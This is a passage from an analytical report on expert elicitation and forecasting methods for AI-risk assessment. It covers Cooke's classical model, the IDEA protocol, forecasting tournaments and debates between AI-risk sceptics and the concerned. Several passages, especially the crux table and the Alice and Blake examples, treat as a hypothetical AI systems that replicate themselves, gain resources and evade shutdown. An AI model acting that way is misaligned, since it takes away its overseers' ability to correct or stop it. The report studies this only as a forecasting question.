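Some simpler methods have better evidence. Dhami and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which researchers asked people to imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had supported the opposite conclusion. This made participants less likely to dismiss evidence they disliked. A panel member who accepts a reassuring test of an AI model could ask whether the same test would have seemed convincing if the model had failed it.

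Training can also help. Karvetski and Mandel cite a study in which analysts judged the probability of two alternatives and then chose between them. Before training, only 53% made choices that matched their probability judgments in all eight problems. After brief training in Bayesian reasoning, 83% did. The analysts became more consistent, but their judgments could still be wrong.

In a 2007 experiment cited by Dhami and colleagues, people gave more coherent and accurate probabilities when the question explicitly stated the alternative. An assessment panel could do this with almost no extra effort by asking members for the probability that a disaster will happen "rather than not happen".

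## Do expert elicitation, scoring and averaging improve probabilities?

Step-by-step reasoning techniques did little to improve analysts' accuracy in trials, but correcting and averaging the analysts' answers helped. Expert elicitation builds on this. It is a formal procedure in which organisers ask each expert for probabilities, record the expert's reasons, and combine the probabilities by a fixed rule. Some organisers also score the experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do better. These methods have a stronger record than assigned opposition, but almost all of that record comes from questions whose answers could soon be checked.

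### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known scoring method, the "classical model". Experts first answer test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not. An ice-sheet specialist might estimate how much ice Iceland's glaciers gained or lost in a particular year.

For each question, the expert gives three values that the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest.

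Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, sets out two scores. The calibration score starts from the gap between the observed shares (s) and the expected shares (p), summed over the four bins:

I(s, p) = Σ s × ln(s ÷ p)

Multiplying this by twice the number of questions, N, gives a test statistic. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a statistic at least that large by bad luck:

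Calibration score = 1 − F(2N × I(s, p))

F is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Scores range from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

Suppose an expert answers ten test questions, and the shares of true values falling in the four bins are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The statistic is 20 × (0.2 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.3 ln 0.667 + 0.2 ln 4), or about 6.2, and the calibration score is about 0.10. The table compares this expert with three others.

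| True answers in the four bins | Answers outside the 90% range | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 4 | 6.2 | 0.10 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Two more misses cut the score from 0.10 to 0.002, so small differences in performance produce large differences in score. The 0.10 is also rather lenient. A calibrated expert would miss four or more of ten 90% ranges only about 1.3% of the time. The score is higher because it tests all four bins at once and because the chi-squared curve is a rough approximation with so few questions.

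An expert can avoid misses by giving uselessly wide ranges, as in the second row. The information score rewards narrow ones. For each question, the organisers take the interval that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extend it by 10% at each end. If r is the fraction of that interval that a bin covers, the expert's information on the question is:

Information = Σ p × ln(p ÷ r)

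The organisers average this score over the questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score, but experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose the expert with the wide ranges has a calibration score of 0.83 and the one with the narrow ranges has 0.10. Multiplying these by their information scores gives about 0.19 and 0.12, so they get 62% and 38% of the weight. With a cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

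The organisers then take a weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. Averaging the end points of their ranges instead can give a badly overconfident result. If one expert's range is 0 to 10 and another's is 90 to 100, averaging the end points gives a range of 45 to 55, which both experts consider very unlikely.

### Do performance weights beat a simple average?

Scoring exposes large differences between experts. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The value of weighting experts by their scores is harder to establish, because the organisers rarely learn the answers to the questions they really care about.

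Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same 33 studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration times information) in all but one study, but the comparison used the same questions to set and judge the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes that objection to earlier validation work and adds that judging the classical model by its own formula may favour it.

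A fairer test is to set the weights using some questions and score the forecasts on others. In 2008, the decision analyst Robert Clemen did this by leaving out one question at a time. He found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later did two analyses, and only one found a significant difference.

Cooke replied that testing performance weights by removing one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert appears four times as credible as the second, and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The tester then scores this forecast on the removed tail. The bias is real, but the example also shows how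 unstable the weights are when they rest on a few questions.

Colson and Cooke therefore tried every way of splitting the test questions into two groups. When they set the weights on 80% of the questions, performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the 33 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about once in a thousand times. When they averaged over all sizes of split, performance weights scored higher in 23 studies, which is weaker evidence but still unlikely to be due to chance. The gains were larger in studies with at least one well-calibrated expert. In four studies, performance weights scored lower at every size of split.

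Colson and Cooke found that, on new questions, performance weights had lower calibration scores than equal weights, about three quarters as high at the 80% split. Their combined scores were still higher because their forecasts were about twice as informative. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports a similar result for a World Health Organization elicitation, in which performance weights had the higher combined score in 62% of cases, while equal weights had slightly better calibration.

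So performance weights mainly make forecasts sharper but slightly less well calibrated. That suits an engineer who needs a usable range, but a panel mainly worried about overconfidence has reason to prefer the simple average, or at least to publish both.

### Ice sheets as a test case

In 2007, Michael Oppenheimer proposed asking small groups of experts for probabilities of severe sea-level rise, and he later helped to do it. *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2019) describes two-day workshops in the United States and Britain with 22 experts in total. The experts discussed the questions together, then answered privately, starting with 16 test questions. On the second day, they saw preliminary combined results and could revise their answers, but few did.

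Only eight of the 22 experts scored above the calibration cutoff of 0.01, six from the US workshop and two from the European one. The other 14 had no influence on the main estimates. The researchers chose this cutoff partly to keep experts from both workshops. The cutoff with the best combined score would have kept only two experts.

For 5°C of warming, the weighted experts gave these estimates of sea-level rise by 2100:

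| | Median | 17% to 83% range | 5% to 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the ice sheets alone | 51 cm | 22–112 cm | 7–178 cm |
| Total rise | 111 cm | 79–174 cm | 62–238 cm |

For a broadly similar scenario, the IPCC's 2013 report had put the ice sheets' contribution at 6 to 35 cm, with a median of 19 cm. The elicitation also produced a probability that engineers can use to decide how high to build a sea wall. The IPCC's 2021 statement that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out did not include one. Two metres lies between the 83rd and 95th percentiles for the total rise, so the experts' combined probability of exceeding it in this scenario was between 5% and 17%.

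The method of combining the answers greatly affected the result. In an earlier trial, nine experts estimated how much the ice sheets would add to sea level with 3°C of warming. Their average estimate was 62 cm with equal weights and 34 cm with performance weights. Bamber and colleagues found that removing any one expert or test question had little effect on the 2018 panel's scores, but this shows only that the result is stable. The test questions concerned measurements that already existed or soon would, and nobody will know until 2100 whether skill at answering them carries over to predicting the collapse of an ice sheet.

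They also asked how the ice sheets' extremes were connected. The chance that three quantities all exceed their 95th percentiles is 0.05³, or about one in 8,000, if they are independent, but 5% if they always move together. Including these connections raised the estimates by roughly 15%. An AI panel would need to ask similar questions, because the categories of harm in surveys such as the 2026 Delphi study share causes.

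Two experts misunderstood the definitions or baselines, and the researchers had to exclude the affected answers. The difficulty for an international AI panel would be more political, because its members might reasonably object to a procedure that gave most of them no say, particularly if the excluded experts came mainly from one region.

### Estimating, discussing and estimating again

A less demanding method keeps everyone in. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), as Hemming, in *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation*, describes it, a diverse group of experts goes through these steps:

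1. Each expert investigates the question alone and gives a private, anonymous estimate.
2. The organisers show the experts how their estimates compare.
3. A facilitator leads a discussion of the differences.
4. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
5. The organisers combine the second estimates, usually by averaging.

The experts do not have to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and find out whether they have read the question differently. Because they give their second estimates privately, they can keep a minority view without having to defend it in front of colleagues.

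*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports a test on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided 76 participants among eight groups and compared their answers with what happened. Group averages were almost always more accurate than individual judgments, and both improved in the second round, after discussion. But every group used the protocol, so the test cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of having more time and a second try.

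The protocol would combine easily with adversarial review. An assigned opponent could speak during the discussion, and the organisers could compare estimates from before and after to see whether people moved toward or away from the eventual answer. To isolate the opponent's effect, they would also need groups that held the same discussion without an opponent.

### The US intelligence tournaments

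The largest experiments on forecasting began in 2011, when a research agency of the US intelligence community paid university teams to compete at predicting world events. Thousands of volunteers answered questions such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It randomly assigned people to different methods, so its comparisons are good evidence of what caused the gains in accuracy.

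| Method | Reported gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Less than an hour of training | 6% to 11% over untrained forecasters |
| Working in teams | 23% over individuals in the first year |
| All methods together | 60% over the tournament's control group in the first year and 78% in the second |

The figures for training come from *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), by Chang, Chen, Mellers and Tetlock, and the other figures come from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015). The training taught people to begin with base rates, average different estimates and watch for common biases. Team members shared information and questioned one another's reasons, but nobody had to argue the opposing side.

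After each year, the project put its most accurate 2% of forecasters, the "superforecasters", into teams of their own. Colson and Cooke see this as support for performance weights, since it gives the other 98% a weight of zero. The comparison is only partly fair, because the project could identify those people from their answers to many questions, whereas a typical elicitation has about ten.

The project also pushed its averages towards 0 or 1. Suppose five analysts each give an event a 70% chance, and each has a different piece of evidence. The average is 70%, but someone who had all five pieces would be more confident. One way to adjust an average p is:

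Adjusted probability = pᵃ ÷ (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, 70% becomes 84%. If such events happen 84% of the time, the adjustment improves the expected Brier score by about 13%, from 0.154 to 0.134. Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested an adjustment of this kind in 2014 on 69 questions answered by more than 1,300 forecasters, and found that it beat several standard ways of combining probabilities.

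Applying this adjustment to AI catastrophes would be dangerous. With a = 2, an average of 5% becomes about 0.3%. The reduction makes sense only if the experts each have separate evidence of safety. Experts on AI risk mostly read the same papers, and when a panel is split between 1% and 30%, its members don't have independent reasons for 5%. Nobody has enough resolved questions about catastrophes to estimate the right value of a.

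### The accuracy of Canadian intelligence forecasts

The tournaments used volunteers, but in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), the psychologist David Mandel and the intelligence manager Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts that analysts had written for the Canadian government. The analysts were good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not, and their probabilities accounted for about 76% of the variance in outcomes. Senior analysts did better than junior ones.

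The forecasters' main fault was underconfidence. Events they considered likely happened more often than they predicted, and those they considered unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more for policy. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the error by mathematically shifting the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

A high score of this kind depends partly on how many forecasts were easy, and the study could include only forecasts with outcomes clear enough to judge. Still, the result suggests a risk in assigned opposition, since a devil's advocate who made these analysts more doubtful would probably have made them less accurate. An agency has to score its past forecasts to know whether its analysts should be more or less confident.

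### AI systems as forecasters

By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions about world events. The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI systems with superforecasters in a test called ForecastBench. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led by 0.017 Brier points in late 2025. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, and one by the company Cassi AI had overtaken the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets.

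Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. The company's *Not So Fast* argues that the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the AI systems are being compared with an old score on different questions. The objection is reasonable, and the institute itself says its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by having professional forecasters and AI systems compete in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how a team of leading AI systems scored against a team of professionals. A score of zero would be a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

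| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places. But in September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

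Choosing the right systems mattered more than having many of them. The team of ten scored −0.26 in the summer, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. This supports selecting forecasters by past accuracy, although the advantage would be exaggerated if Metaculus picked the ten using the same questions on which the teams were scored.

An assessment panel could use AI forecasting systems to get a quick outside estimate for every checkable claim in a draft. Hiring superforecasters to do this would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But Alexander also points out that nobody yet knows how much less accurate the systems are on less conventional questions, such as conditional ones. AI risk reports depend on conditional questions, such as what will happen if governments add no safeguards. Some of the leading systems also come from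 Google DeepMind and xAI, so a panel that used them would be relying on AI developers' products to estimate the risks of those same developers' products.

### Finding test questions for AI risk

Test questions have to be "closely related" to the questions of interest, as *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance* puts it. For AI, a panel could ask experts to predict next year's benchmark scores, the number of reported cyberattacks that used AI agents, or how often new models will break rules in safety tests. The panel would have answers within months. Good scores would be a reason to trust an expert on how quickly capabilities and incidents will grow. They would be a much weaker reason to trust the expert on whether an incident could grow into one that kills a million people, because that also depends on how governments, companies and attackers respond.

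The answers to many such questions also have a common cause. One unexpectedly strong model can push ten benchmark scores above an expert's 95% points at once. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a perfectly calibrated expert can fail the test after a single such surprise. In the extreme case, the ten questions amount to one, so all the answers land in the same bin and the expert's calibration score is about 0.001 at best. A panel would need test questions from different areas of AI, or a correction for the dependence.

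Experts' probabilities for rare events are the hardest to test. The ice-sheet study used 16 test questions, so a calibrated expert should expect fewer than one true answer to fall above their 95th percentiles. The score is therefore a weak check on the top 5% of an expert's distribution, and it doesn't measure how the expert divides that 5% between bad outcomes and catastrophic ones. A panel would need a thousand test questions to expect even one answer above an expert's 99.9th percentile. Two experts with identical scores could therefore give probabilities of catastrophe that differ by a factor of a hundred, and the panel would have to compare their reasons instead.

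## Do opposed forecasters of AI risk converge, and who has been more accurate so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposed views on AI risk, given them weeks or months to argue, and recorded their probabilities before and after. The two sides ended almost as far apart as they began. The institute has since scored some of the short-run forecasts. Neither side was more accurate overall, but the side more worried about AI predicted AI progress better.

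### The 2022 tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. They forecast alone, then with others from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. The organizers offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive reasons and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts, so anyone who thought the others were badly wrong had a financial motive to convince them.

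These were the median forecasts for 2100, where a catastrophe means the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the figures for all causes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the figures for AI, for which the experts are AI specialists.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
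|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. People who gave high risk estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, so part of the disagreement may be about how fragile the world is rather than about AI.

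Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events won't soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those people expected the danger to come later.

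The debate may also have been too limited to persuade anyone. In comments under the institute's announcement, one participant recalls waiting more than a week for replies, and another doubts that written threads suited such complex topics. Another commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts were also not a neutral sample, since about 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

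### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and the concerned

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether a smaller and more intensive debate would do better, using an adversarial collaboration with 22 people. The eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had given good reasons. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to give more than 10%. The organisers found them largely through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

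The sceptics read essays that argue for taking AI risk seriously, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the dispute. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

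Everyone estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant human extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

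The concerned group's median estimate went from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. The debate may have caused little of even that small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said this was because of how governments and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and politicians were starting to take notice. The project had no comparison group that followed the same news without debating. People chosen for their extreme estimates also tend to give slightly less extreme ones the next time, even without a debate.

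Misunderstanding does not seem to have been the main obstacle to agreement. At the end, each side listed the best arguments for the other's position, and the lists closely matched what the other side had written for itself. Rosenberg and colleagues consider this only moderate evidence, because a person can summarise an argument correctly without seeing why others find it compelling. Some participants also said the other group had misunderstood them.

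Scholars in adversarial collaborations on scientific questions report more change in beliefs than the forecasters showed. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run a study together and look at the result, whereas the forecasters were arguing about an event that may never happen.

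### The search for cruxes

In this project, a crux is a question whose answer would change people's estimates of the long-run risk. Most of the cruxes had a deadline of 2030. A crux is valuable only if both answers are reasonably likely, since people will probably learn nothing from asking about an alarming event that nobody expects.

Participants and organisers proposed about 250 ideas. The participants then made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four more detailed questions. For each one, they estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. The organisers then calculated how likely a catastrophe would be if the event did not happen. For example, suppose Alice puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and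 that catastrophe would then be 28% likely. Her estimate if AI does not learn this must be (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

The table shows the median answers for five of the cruxes. Before considering any crux, the concerned group gave a median probability of 25% for existential catastrophe, and the sceptics gave 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
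|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
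| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |

The crux about replication brought the two sides closer together than any other. This crux is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group will conclude that the best models can do all three things. It was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

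Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with two participants under the pseudonyms Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, puts the risk at 0.2%, and Yael puts it at 22.9%, so they are 22.7 percentage points apart. If evaluators find the dangerous abilities, Yael will go up to 30.5% and Blake will barely move, so the gap will grow to about 30.3 points. If they do not, Yael will come down to 19.4% and the gap will shrink to 19.2 points. Blake gives the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gives it 31.5%. The researchers combine these into 22.2%, which makes the expected gap:

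0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

That is about 1 point less than the present gap. Rosenberg and colleagues report a reduction of 1.2 points, or 5.35% of the disagreement, apparently because they measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, about 95% of the gap would remain.

Even this narrowing depends on whose probability of the discovery one uses. The expected gap is still 22.7 points with Yael's 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 with Blake's 15%. This is because nobody with consistent probabilities can expect to become less worried on average, since they would already have lowered their estimate. Blake doesn't expect Yael's fears to come true, and so expects the gap to narrow.

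Consistency also limits how much sceptics can expect any crux to change their forecasts. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% risk already amounts to 0.1%. A crux that explains little of the gap between the two sides may therefore still be one of the best that exist.

The 5% figure is for a typical pair, and pairs vary widely. The same crux would remove about 23% of one pair's disagreement, but would move a few pairs further apart. The percentages for separate cruxes also cannot be added together, because the cruxes may overlap. Ten cruxes worth 5% each might account for half the disagreement, or for little more than 5% if they all measure the same thing. Nobody asked the participants how they would react to several of the events at once.

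### Whose opinions count, and what growth would mean

Among the cruxes with a 2030 deadline, the most informative for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics would raise their estimate tenfold if the median superforecaster's estimate reached 5%. The concerned group would cut its estimate from 25% to 6% if the alignment researchers became less worried, but seven of the nine sceptics who answered that question would not change theirs. In expectation, learning what the researchers think in 2030 would widen the typical pair's disagreement by about 10%.

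A panel that consults an eminent authority to settle a dispute could have the same problem, because one side may see the authority's opinion as strong evidence and the other may see it as an opponent's view.

Several often-discussed topics were poor cruxes. The median participant in each group would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or if the US government required tests of AI systems before deployment.

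Participants disagreed about whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. The median probability was 43% in the concerned group and 2% among the sceptics. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some reasoned that AI powerful enough to cause such growth would be dangerous, and others that AI has to be controllable to be so useful. A panel that settled the growth forecast would therefore still have to work out what growth implies for risk.

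### Long horizons and the burden of proof

The two groups agreed more about the distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics' median probability was 90%, and the concerned group's was 88%.

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or very low human well-being.

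| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are medians of separate answers, so they do not have to add up. The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics spread it over the whole millennium. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI.

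The two groups' agreement is real, but it comes partly from widening the question. On the narrower question of whether AI will deliberately cause human extinction by 2100, their medians were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. Forecasts for the year 3023 are also even harder to check than forecasts for 2100.

The two groups also disagreed about which side had the burden of proof. The sceptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong in a short time, while the concerned group argued that survival would require many things to go right. These framings can produce very different numbers from similar-looking assumptions. If extinction requires five independent failures and each has a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent successes and each has a 95% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. These results are close to the two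 groups' medians, although the participants did not calculate their forecasts this way.

The groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which drove many large mammals to extinction. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems behaving dangerously. An assigned opponent could ask a panel which comparison its estimate starts from, but benchmark results by 2030 are unlikely to show that either is the wrong starting point.

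Opposed forecasters may disagree less about policy than about probabilities. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are "too damn high".

### Who was right about the first few years

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the probabilities they had given to what actually happened:

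| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts' median forecast had been 2030 and the superforecasters' had been 2035, so both groups predicted too late a date, but the experts were closer.

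On each of the four questions, the experts gave the outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Taken together, the results probably favour the experts' forecasts by a factor of around three or four. Multiplying the four ratios would give a factor of about 65, but the outcomes were not independent, because all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

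On climate technology, both groups made the opposite mistake, overestimating progress, and the experts did so by more. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. One possible explanation is that specialists expect their own field to move quickly. That would make their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast and less accurate when it is slow, so their accuracy in a fast-moving field would not by itself show better judgment.

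Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Individual forecasters of both kinds failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

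The institute also checked whether more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-run risks. The correlations were close to zero for every risk, and none was statistically significant. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because there were few questions, and many were about rare events or slow-moving quantities for which "no change" was a good answer. Still, neither side can cite its overall record in the tournament as a reason to trust its extinction forecast. The experts can cite their better record on AI, but those questions were about capabilities rather than deaths.

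### A continuing panel and a statement of common ground

In 2025, the institute began regularly surveying a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to disagreement between experts. Even if debate brought all the experts to the same view, about half of the variation would therefore remain.

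The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel repeated a question for the first time in 2026. The question was about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeating a question shows whether people revise their views as events unfold, which a single survey cannot do. A later round, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, as well as smaller AI incidents and losses from cybercrime. The institute is more likely to be able to score forecasts about the smaller events.

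Some opponents have looked for agreement without using probabilities. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems that automate AI research and far surpass people within a few years. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. In November 2025, authors from both camps published a list of points of agreement in the magazine Asterisk. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved alignment, and that governments need to know more about what AI companies are doing. They also accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can might not arrive this decade, but would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon.

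The list narrows the dispute to when such AI will arrive and how quickly it will spread. Nobody recorded the authors' views on each point beforehand, and they may have agreed on every point from the start, so the list is not evidence that debate changes minds.

### Judging forecasts that nobody can check yet

One way to judge a forecast for 2100 is to score the same person on questions with earlier deadlines. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* proposes new tournaments that would hold forecasters to account for their short-term accuracy. But people with opposite views of 2100 often expect much the same from the next few years. In the tournament, the participants most and least worried about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators. When both sides make the same prediction, its outcome cannot show which of them is right about the long run.

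Even when the two groups' forecasts differ, only one of the possible answers may help show which group is more accurate. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts, who thought it nine times as likely, but a "no" would hardly favour either group, because the experts gave it a 91% chance and the superforecasters 99%.

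Conditional forecasts, such as those in the search for cruxes, directly connect the short run to the long run. If Yael says now that a clean result from evaluators would lower Yael's estimate of the risk to 19.4%, anyone can check in 2031 whether the estimate has fallen. This makes it harder to dismiss unwelcome evidence. But the check tests whether Yael is consistent, not whether 19.4% is correct. Forecasters can also say, often truthfully, that other news has cancelled out the change.

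The conditions can be ambiguous. A strict new law on AI might lower the risk, but it might also be a sign that something alarming had led governments to pass it. Rosenberg and colleagues think most of their participants took such signals into account, so the answers do not show whether participants thought the law itself would help. Forecasters may also imagine different events when given the same condition. If the condition is that an AI has evaded shutdown, a worried forecaster may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory test that barely meets the definition.

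The institute's third method is to score people on "intersubjective accuracy", meaning how well they predict other participants' forecasts. The scores are available immediately, and people who understand how others think may also be better at weighing their arguments. In the tournament, people with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how worried the others were.

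This result is not evidence for the sceptics' view, because the method rewards knowledge of the prevailing opinion, whether or not that opinion is true. If most of a group puts a risk at 1%, someone who believes it is 20% can get a perfect score by predicting that the others will say 1%, so the score is no reason to prefer either figure. People with unusual views may also score worse, even if they are right, just because they know fewer people who disagree with them.

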